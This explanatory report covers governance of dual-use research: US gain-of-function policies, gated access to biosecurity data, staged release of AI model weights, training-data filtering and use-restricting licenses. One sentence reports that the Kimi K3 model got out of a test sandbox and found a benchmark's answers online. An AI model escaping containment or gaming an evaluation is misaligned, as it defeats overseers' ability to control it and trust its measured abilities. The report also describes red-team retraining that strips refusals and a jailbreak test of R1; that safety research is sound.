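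### Moving review to the grant

The government responded to the bird flu dispute by reviewing research earlier. In March 2012 it issued a policy on "dual use research of concern", a term the NSABB had coined for the small share of biology that others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The policy covered federally funded work with 15 named agents and toxins if it fell into one of seven categories of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible. Researchers had to assess the risk and, if necessary, agree on a plan with the agency that funded them. The plan could limit where and how they published, or ask them to leave something out voluntarily. In the worst cases the agency could classify the work or withdraw the funding. In April the government removed the task of reviewing specific experiments from the NSABB's charter.

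Agencies seem to have made little use of the power to ask for omissions. The White House told the National Academies that no agency had reported a voluntary redaction as part of a plan under the 2012 policy. The health department took almost the opposite approach to new bird flu proposals in 2013. It would fund them only if the researchers expected to share the results widely, so it had to decide about publication before the experiment began.

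In 2014 the government gave universities and other institutions their own duties, including setting up a committee to review such research. Accidents at federal laboratories that summer shifted attention from misuse to safety, and in October the government paused funding for certain gain-of-function studies, which give an organism new or stronger properties. Guidance in 2017 recommended reviewing work on enhanced pandemic pathogens before funding it, and in 2024 the government issued a single policy on both kinds of research.

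Several experts told the National Academies that the list of agents caught harmless studies of listed organisms and missed worrying work on others. The milk paper was a mathematical model by people who worked outside the laboratories such rules were written for. The policies also covered only research that was federally funded or done at institutions that received federal funding.

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work and directed the White House science office to replace the 2024 policy. The order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

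The U.S. Government published the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on July 20, 2026. It covers any biological agent and relies on a judgment of risk rather than lists of named agents. The government will not fund research that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. The outcomes closely follow the seven categories of 2012. A project with only the potential to lead to one of them may still receive funding after a review.

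Before applying for a grant, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the project falls into either group. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution weigh its risks and benefits. A single independent body then reviews the project for the whole government, ideally within 90 days, and advises the agency on whether to fund it. This body may also audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their projects raised no concern. Researchers must keep reassessing their work, so an unexpected result can reopen the decision. If the work may have crossed into the prohibited group, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who don't can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

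The policy is much less demanding of journals. It suggests that they consider a review procedure for such papers and that editors could examine them more strictly than usual. Its main aim is to prevent dangerous results from being produced, so that nobody has to decide whether to publish them. The prohibition doesn't cover purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. Without such a link, a study could use software to design a dangerous organism, but the policy would apply to a proposal to build it.

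NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced the change to researchers on July 28. The policy gave agencies 90 days to create the independent review body and institutions 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to set up their committees. The suspension from the 2025 order stays in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new reviews are in place, so in late 2026 researchers are working under both the suspension and the new policy.

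Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warned that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Their warning reflects the main drawback of judging so early. If an agency refuses a project, nobody gets its benefits or learns whether the fears were justified. Reviewers also have to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done. Institutions that take no federal money are still only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, and the government notes that stopping privately funded work would require a new law.

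### Skill and setting

All these policies assume that reviewers can recognise dangerous knowledge by looking at the research. Some critics think the danger depends mostly on who has the knowledge and what else they have. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that even in the bird flu case, someone with the full published methods would have needed further technical knowledge and skill to repeat the work.

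Sam Weiss Evans, then at Harvard, developed this criticism in a paper for the National Academies. Evans argued that nobody can fully know at a given moment whether a piece of knowledge is a security concern, because that depends on who is using it, their intentions and resources, and what they combine it with. A reviewer who looks only at technical risk will miss most of this. The biologist Tim Stearns made a related complaint that policies warn scientists about "adversaries" without identifying them or describing what they can do.

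This is close to the general argument for judging at use, but Evans did not want an official to approve each reader. Evans preferred networks of scientists, officials, companies and non-governmental organisations that would keep revising their view of what was worrying, and training to help researchers judge for themselves. Such networks might notice a new danger sooner than reviewers working from a fixed list, but it is harder to see how they would stop a particular person from misusing a paper already online.

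Imperiale and David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, accepted that danger depends on context but still wanted some control over information. They thought that one deliberate misuse could do enormous harm, and that slowing down malicious people was worthwhile even if nobody could stop them completely. Relman described a system that would give sensitive findings quickly to people who could reduce the risk, and to everyone else after those people had reduced it. The purpose was to gain time, because he expected permanent secrecy to fail.

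The skill barrier can also fall as equipment and software improve, and a reviewer at publication cannot know when that will happen.

### Giving the details to approved readers

Thirteen years after the bird flu papers, a group led by Microsoft researchers put something like Relman's system into practice. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. In late 2023 the group found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of toxins and other proteins of concern that the screening software failed to recognise. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the group worked in confidence with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to improve the software, and disclosed the problem only after companies had widely adopted the fix. They borrowed this approach from security researchers, who disclose software flaws in a similar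 way.

The researchers still had to decide how much to publish. They consulted government agencies and biosecurity groups. Some wanted full openness so that others could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. *Science* rejected the first version because it described the work too vaguely for others to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was not surprised, since the details needed to repeat the study would also help someone with bad intentions.

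They published the paper in October 2025 and left the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Anyone who wants them must give IBBIS their name, institution and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Approved applicants sign an agreement that is suited to what they receive and includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material more widely if the risk falls. Microsoft gave it an endowment to pay for the programme indefinitely, and another organisation will take over if IBBIS closes.

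This arrangement answers most of the questions that Campbell had thought impractical to resolve. IBBIS holds the data, the criteria are public, a committee decides and the process is funded. Confidentiality is still the weak point, because the committee judges each applicant's stated purpose only once, before handing over the material, and then relies on a signed promise. Even so, gated release lets the committee decide later and with better information than a journal could when deciding for all its readers.

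The case was also unusually favourable. A fix existed, the affected companies could install it, and the researchers wanted to restrict their data and had the money to do so. Microsoft described the arrangement when it began, so its account contains no evidence about how well the committee identifies dishonest applicants or whether recipients keep their promises.

Many institutions have no regular procedure for deciding whether to disclose a finding that is scientifically valuable but could help someone cause serious harm. RAND, an American research organisation, has drafted one. It centres on a two-part assessment, divided into tiers, for the scientists, funders and research managers who make this decision. RAND calls the procedure a "living framework", meaning that it expects to revise it.

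### Biosecurity Data Levels

In February 2026 a group of researchers proposed controlling certain biological data before anyone posts it online, because they worried it could teach an AI model to design more dangerous viruses. Some developers have left viral data out of training, but other people can add it back by training the model further on public data. Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's leaders, told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access" but objected to posting the data where nobody could trace who downloaded it (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

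*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from it. Each higher level adds to the restrictions of the one below. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

| Level | Data covered | What access would require |
|---|---|---|
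| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below, which is the vast majority | Nothing, though the provider may monitor use |
| BDL-1 | General data on the genes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of downloads and stated purposes and a limit on volume |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range and evasion of detection, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Proof of identity, with a physical security key |
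| BDL-3 | Data on how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the particular use, with work done in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous to humans than known natural strains | Advance screening of the user, with the strictest monitoring in a secure environment |

At BDL-2 the provider mainly checks who is asking. From BDL-3 up, someone also approves the planned work, and the data stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system like those that already hold some health records. Researchers send their programs to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Bloomfield and colleagues would not let them export the raw weights of a model trained there on highly hazardous data. Their top two levels are closer to late binding than the IBBIS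 arrangement is, because the provider keeps the data and can refuse the next request.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board, with rules for all scientists, not just those with government grants. The rules would cover only newly created data. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and researchers could then appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues think earlier policies relied too heavily on vague tests, such as whether a researcher could "reasonably anticipate" a dangerous result, and on oversight by the agencies that funded the work. They prefer rules that name the virus families, types of data and quantities covered.

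Bloomfield and colleagues cannot yet write those rules with much confidence. They set their levels on the assumption that data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour are especially useful for building a dangerous model. But several models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. If models can learn enough from large amounts of this lower-level data, the scheme will restrict the wrong material, and the researchers acknowledge that they would then have to revise it. Some of the safeguards are also immature. Hidden markers meant to trace leaked data may not survive editing, and secure environments are unproven for very large training runs.

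Researchers may have little reason to cooperate, either. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, points out that promotion committees have only recently begun to reward open software and are unlikely to give similar credit for a restricted release. A small laboratory would also have to pay to maintain the access system for years. The paper discusses a related proposal for biological AI tools, but the same problem would arise with data.

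The same academic raised a more serious difficulty in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Early in the pandemic, laboratories around the world measured how changes in the new coronavirus affected how well it could enter human cells and escape antibodies. Under the proposal, much of that work might have been classed as BDL-3 or BDL-4. Vaccine designers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020.

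Even the first SARS-CoV-2 genome would probably have counted as BDL-1. China's disease control agency shared it through the GISAID database on January 10, 2020, less than 48 hours after obtaining the first sequences, according to GISAID's *Data availability* (2023). BDL-1 might have done little harm, because GISAID already requires users to register and accept its terms. The higher levels, with approval for each use, could have delayed access by weeks.

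Bloomfield and colleagues had anticipated the problem by proposing to lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. In the *Science* version, they suggested that expert panels could make this decision. The Virginia academic accepts the exception but doubts that it would work quickly enough. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and a panel would have had to judge whether the outbreak was significant before most governments had begun to respond.

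An automatic exception for any new human outbreak would avoid that delay, but it would also release some of the most sensitive data when scientists knew least about the virus. A panel that later changed its mind could not get the copies back.

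## Releasing model weights in stages

Unlike a journal, the developer of an AI model can let people use the model on the developer's own servers, watch what they do, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Each step of such a staged release still binds permission early, because it settles what a whole group may do without examining any particular use. But the developer makes several decisions instead of one and can learn between them.

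### The steps

Some developers publish a small version of a model first and larger versions later. Others start with the full model but offer only hosted access, or give copies to a few approved users.

Suppose the developer of the speech model in the hearing-laboratory example chose to stage its release. Its staff would first test how well the model clones voices, both in the form they planned to release and after retraining it to ignore its safeguards, since a determined stranger could do the same. Next, the developer would let a few outsiders, perhaps a bank's fraud team and some speech scientists, try the model under an agreement. It would then let the public use the model on its own servers, and finally publish the weights.

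*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes that companies record such plans in a grid. Each row is a group of users, such as governments, trusted auditors, researchers or the public, and each column is a form of access (a chat page, a programming interface, a service for further training, or downloadable weights). For each combination, the company records whether the evidence supports access, counts against it, or is insufficient to decide. The speech developer might conclude that anyone may use the chat page but only auditors may retrain the model. If the evidence about a group is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest a sustained trial on a closely monitored server before going further.

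They also want companies to commit in advance to the conditions for widening or withdrawing access. The speech developer might promise to withhold the weights if the retrained version could imitate a stranger more convincingly than any free program, or if fraudsters on the hosted version kept returning under new names. These conditions are most useful if the developer sets them before seeing any results. Staff who have spent months on a model that customers are expecting have a strong incentive to interpret a doubtful result favorably, much like researchers who have finished a paper.

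*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, because auditors who depend on the developer may fear losing access if they report something unflattering. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) still found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to open an advanced model, so one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

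The developer can reverse every step except the last. It can close accounts or end a tester's agreement, but it cannot stop people passing on published weights. NTIA gives the example of the French company Mistral, which published a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer also cannot improve the safeguards in those copies when somebody finds a weakness. Legal demands may reach users of very large or popular models more easily than people running a small model at home, because the former are more likely to run in commercial data centres.

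### GPT-2

OpenAI, an American AI company, released GPT-2, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it, in stages in 2019. OpenAI had built four versions, ranging from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It published the smallest version in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest in November.

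*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did in those nine months. Four research organisations got early access, either under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written text misleads people, and the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas examined whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone retrained the model. In May OpenAI also published sample text from all four versions, so people building detectors could work with the largest model's output six months before the public could download the model.

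OpenAI's staff watched forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. They saw people talk about misusing GPT-2, but found no direct misuse and only a few explicit plans. OpenAI attributed this talk, which had faded by mid-May, to press coverage. The people discussing misuse seemed to know little about machine learning. Research at Cornell suggested that readers found the largest version not much more convincing than the one before it. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

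This was encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not easily observe skilled criminals or governments, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar programs. Experience with a small model is also a poor guide to abilities that appear only in a larger one.

Students in Munich and at Brown University independently rebuilt GPT-2. Connor Leahy, in Munich, decided against publishing after talking to other researchers, while the Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that building one was feasible. As in the unilateralist's curse, the outcome depended on whoever was most willing to publish. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could reproduce its results anyway, so it had much less to decide by November than in February.

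OpenAI had found minimal evidence of misuse by the time it published the largest version of GPT-2. The delay may have helped prevent misuse, or the danger may have been small anyway, since getting GPT-2 to produce convincing messages reliably took a lot of human supervision. Nobody can tell from a single release which explanation is right.

### When the weights leak

A staged release works only if the developer controls when each step happens. In 2022 the British company Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman.

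Meta lost control of a gated release in 2023. On February 24 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, for non-commercial use only. Within about a week, somebody had posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous forum. By mid-March, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and a Stanford group had shown that it could be trained to follow instructions for less than $600. People with the leaked files could therefore modify the model as well as run it.

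Meta screened its applicants, but restricting access to downloadable files works only if no recipient passes them on. If each of 1,000 recipients has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Better screening lowers the risk from each person, but every new recipient adds to the total risk. A developer who sends copies to more testers therefore learns more about the model but is less likely to still be able to choose whether to release it widely. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its license.

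### DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, the day it launched the model. It had offered a lighter preview on its website since November. Its report on R1 concentrated on mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and included no tests of dangerous abilities. On January 31, researchers at the American networking company Cisco reported that R1 had complied with all 50 harmful requests in their test. By then DeepSeek could fix only the version on its own servers, not the copies others had downloaded. Hosting R1 for eleven days before releasing the weights would have been long enough to find the problem.

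Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that a closed model had reached R1's overall score 130 days earlier. That model was available only through its developer's servers, so R1 added much more to what people could download than to what they could already do.

OpenAI did most of its safety work on gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, before releasing them on August 5, 2025. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had postponed the release in July for more safety tests and pointed out that the company could not take the weights back. The testers assumed that anybody who wanted a dangerous version would retrain the model, so they made dangerous versions themselves. They trained the larger of the two models, which has about 120 billion parameters, to stop refusing requests. They then trained it to do as well as possible on weapons-related biology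 tasks, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and of other companies' open models.

The retrained versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its own "High" threshold for biological and cyber risk. gpt-oss added at most a little biological capability beyond existing open models, because those models came close to it on most of the tests. OpenAI published both gpt-oss models on the basis of these results.

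A worst-case test like this examines what people could do with a model after release, without the developer having to observe a real attack. But it gives only a lower bound, because retraining methods improve and people can apply newer methods to weights already released. This limit holds even though OpenAI's team had plenty of skill and computing power. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision, although outside experts reviewed the method.

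### Twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro

In 2026, Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, hosted Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before releasing its weights. It opened the model to users of its apps and programming interface on October 23 and published the weights on November 4, the deadline given in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Few people could run the model at home, because the 2.8 trillion parameters listed on its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, would fill about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each.

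Moonshot announced the deadline at launch, before the public had tried the model. A hosted stage with a fixed end date is a safeguard only if the company is willing to delay releasing the weights.

Twelve days is long enough to find obvious faults, as Cisco's test of R1 suggests, and to check some of the developer's benchmark scores. It is short for more ambitious work, such as substantial research on how a system affects society, which Solaiman estimates generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

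The previous model, Kimi K3, shows that outsiders can miss things during a hosted stage. Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July 2026, and British and American government testers published a preliminary assessment of its hacking ability on July 23. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's hosting setup limited the testers to a selection of tests. Their overall estimate relied on a single benchmark, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%.

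AISI intended to run its usual, broader tests once Moonshot had published K3's weights, so the better evidence would arrive too late to affect the decision to publish them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August K3 also got out of a test sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and found a benchmark's answers online.

Rare misuse is even harder to catch. If a serious case happens at random about once a month and the host notices every one, the chance of seeing none in twelve days is e^(−12/30), or about 67%. The chance of seeing none in nine months, the length of GPT-2's staged release, is about 0.01%.

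The people who use a hosted model are a poor sample of those who will use the weights. A criminal who knows when the weights will be released can wait and then work unobserved. A host that blocks some requests also learns how people use the model with those blocks in place, but the downloaded weights don't include them.

The two-period example from earlier assumed that the owner always finds out by the end of period one whether the artifact is dangerous. Suppose instead that the owner of a dangerous artifact finds out with probability d, and opens the artifact in period two unless it has found a danger. Period two is then worth 4 + 4d, so learning adds 4 if the hosted stage reveals every danger but only 1 if it reveals a quarter of them. A twelve-day stage does little else for safety, because it delays the harms and the benefits by only twelve days. Almost all of its value therefore depends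 on d, which is probably low for the dangers that matter most.

### Limits built into the weights

A developer can try to leave dangerous abilities out of a model before releasing its weights. The usual safeguards train a model to refuse certain requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights and further training can remove the refusals. Özcan and colleagues note that users can even weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model. If the model never learned the dangerous material, anyone who wants to add it has to find it and train the model on it.

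Leaving material out of the training data fixes permission for everybody before the model exists, so a vaccine researcher who downloads the model loses the same abilities as a terrorist does.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how long such a limit lasts. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The filtering used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents and a small language model to check them, and it added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The models trained on filtered text did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology, but they matched the other models on unrelated subjects.

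The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on relevant text. The effect of filtering survived up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. But filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gave it, for example through a search tool, which is a bigger gap now that models routinely search the web. The models were also small. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters, and a larger model may work out more of the missing material from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

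Evo 2, a model of DNA that the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in February 2025, is a larger practical case. Its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code but excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. As they had hoped, the model did poorly on tasks involving those viruses. Later that year other researchers found that further training restored some of the missing ability, though the model's performance remained modest in at least one test. One team also found traces of the ability in the original model. The excluded data were public and would remain so under the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, which cover only new data.

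According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that its model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the increase to security-related text in one phase of training and security exercises in a later one. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3. They also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can try many targets and needs only some of the attempts to work. The effect was probably small because breaking into software takes much the same skill as writing and repairing it, which Moonshot wanted to keep. That skill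 is harder to separate out than dangerous facts about a pathogen are from the rest of biology.

Moonshot defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open access would help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. But, as with R1, existing open models are the better baseline. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it, so by that comparison they mattered more than a drop of 9.5 points suggests.

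Filtering forces the developer to make one choice for all users, and modular training might avoid this. The developer tries to confine knowledge of a subject to one part of the network during training. It can then remove that part from the copy it publishes, and could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users. Permission to use the dangerous part would then be decided at each use, and permission to use the rest would be decided once, at release.

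In December 2025 researchers working with Anthropic, an American AI company, tested a method of this kind on small models trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. It worked better than filtering when some of the text was mislabelled. Knowledge of biology was also harder to restore than after a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. In July 2026 Anthropic cited newer research on modular training, which it had done with the company AE Studio, as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic gave no figures, and argued that tests before release should determine whether a particular model is safe enough. Removing a module would not by itself stop users from supplying the missing information, which was also the main weakness of filtering.

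### How far open models trail closed ones

A company that keeps a dangerous model closed delays open access to the model's abilities only until someone else publishes the weights of an equally capable one. The research group Epoch AI collects several of its estimates of this lag in *Open-weight models*. AISI and Raschka have also estimated it.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
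|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Overall | 93 days for the best open model, 177 days for the best American one |

The figures do not show a clear trend because they come from different tests. AISI's own measure did fall from its level of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But AISI warned that this fall did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. All of these comparisons start from models the public could use, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

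The best open model in Raschka's comparison is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights. The hosted stage accounts for twelve of those days, so the lag would have been 52 days if Moonshot had published the weights at launch.

Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models from Anthropic, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model didn't get as far, but a user could make many more attempts with it for the same money.

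AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar abilities without the safeguards. Four to seven months may be enough for a software company that works quickly, but users also need to receive the fixes. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a newer open model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were visible in the code before users received them.

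In biology, the lag would help much less. Anthropic worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If so, a head start of a few months would end long before defences were ready.

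## Licenses that restrict use

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up technical control of them but can still give each copy a license that restricts its use. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed such licenses to make responsible use "legally enforceable". Common software licenses don't limit use, and few research teams can write their own agreements. The rest often had to choose between publishing without restrictions and not publishing at all, as McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues explain in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024).

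### What the license contains

Suppose the developer of the speech model in the hearing-laboratory example publishes it under such a license. The license lets anyone copy, run, change and share the model, except for a list of forbidden uses, where the developer includes cloning a voice without its owner's consent. Anyone who shares the model or a derivative of it must pass the list on. Users who break the terms lose their permission, and the developer can sue them or demand that they stop.

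The requirement to pass on the license's terms is supposed to apply the developer's judgment about acceptable uses to people the developer has never dealt with. Programmers had long used the same method in "copyleft" licenses, which require anyone who shares a modified program to share it under the original terms.

The best-known licenses that restrict use are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under one in 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came with another. An OpenRAIL license allows any use, including commercial use, that is not on its list of prohibited uses, while a ResearchRAIL license allows only research. Under Stable Diffusion's license, people who distribute the model must include the restrictions in their own agreements with users.

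Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* grants permission to use the model and requires users to follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*. Distributors must include an attribution notice, and people who build a new model with Llama must begin its name with "Llama". If a user breaks the terms, Meta can end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model.

| Subject | BigScience's RAIL license | Llama 4 |
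|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Bans using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" | Bans taking part in harassment, promoting it or making it easier |
| Medicine | Bans giving medical advice and interpreting medical results | Bans practising medicine without a license |
| Crime prediction | Bans predicting whether a person will commit fraud or another crime | No specific ban |
| Military use | No specific ban | Banned |
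| Removing safeguards | No specific ban | Banned |
| Location | Same terms everywhere | No rights to the multimodal models for people and companies based in the European Union, though they may use finished products that contain them |
| Size of company | Same terms for all | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission |

BigScience's medical clause covers the activity whoever carries it out, so it restricts doctors as well as people without medical qualifications. Whether Meta's clause applies depends on the user's qualifications, which Meta cannot know at release but the user knows later. Meta's clause therefore leaves more of the decision to the moment of use, but the user makes that decision.

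Other clauses leave a lot to interpretation. A restaurant critic who uses BLOOM to sharpen a hostile review is arguably disparaging someone, which the license prohibits. The license's wording is set at release, and no one is designated to decide whether a particular use counts as disparagement, so the question stays open unless it reaches a court.

McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses into 22 kinds of restriction. Nearly all the licenses covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, but they differed on much else. The researchers wanted developers to choose from a standard set of clauses, and in March 2024 they put a license generator online with ten required clauses and fifteen optional ones. People used it to make 308 licenses in 14 months. They rarely chose the clauses on warfare and physical injury, perhaps because few could imagine a text generator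 causing either.

### The move back to permissive terms

Use-restricting licenses spread quickly at first. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, RAIL licenses covered 1% of licensed models in September 2022 and 24% in January 2024. Much of the growth came from image generators, after Stable Diffusion adopted a RAIL license. RAIL licenses ranked only fourth by downloads, behind the Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses. Apache and MIT are permissive licenses, which let people do almost anything with a work if they keep its notices.

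Permissive terms are well ahead in two later counts, one in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) and the other in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

| Date | Models counted | With use restrictions | With permissive or other open-source licenses |
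|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 174,163 with a license | 26% (RAIL and Llama 2) | 56% (Apache and MIT only) |
| 2025 | Almost 650,000 with a license | 12.1% | 61.5% |
| January 2026 | The 500 most downloaded | 21.2% | 61.4% |

The share of licensed models with restrictions roughly halved between the first two counts, but the number of such models rose from about 45,000 to about 79,000. The 2026 figure covers only popular models, so it does not show a recovery. In that sample, 17.8% of models had custom licenses with use policies. Another 3.4% belonged to Google's Gemma family, which had a separate policy.

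The leading developers have since moved further towards permissive terms. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in 2026. Meta did the same with Muse Glimmer on August 10, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). DeepSeek had attached use restrictions to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT license. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, and Alibaba uses it for most of its Qwen models.

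McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers worry about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court. Stable Diffusion's developers moved from a restrictive license to an open-source one and back. Restrictions on a dataset can complicate the release of models trained on it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, first published its Dolma text collection with use restrictions. It later dropped them, which allowed it to release its OLMo models under Apache 2.0.

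### Finding out about a breach

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model into a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta's policy banned military uses, and the company said any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised. It also called a single outdated model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegations as an example of how hard license terms can be to enforce.

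Reuters learned of the project because the researchers had described it in a paper. A laboratory that kept quiet would probably have escaped notice.

A few days later, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies, and companies working with them, could use Llama. A license therefore allows some late decisions, because the owner of a model can waive a restriction for a new user at any time. Withholding permission is usually harder, and a refusal from Meta had no practical effect on a Chinese laboratory that already had the files.

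McDuff and colleagues describe tools for detecting breaches as "severely lacking". Software can scan a company's code and find a licensed model in it, but the scan does not show what the company uses the model for. Researchers are working on fingerprints that identify a model and watermarks that identify its output. These might one day show that a cloned voice came from a particular speech model, but the developer would still have to find out who made the recording and whether the speaker had agreed. McDuff and colleagues also note that universities and small organisations lack the resources to watch for misuse. Meta asks the public to report breaches, which works best when they are visible.

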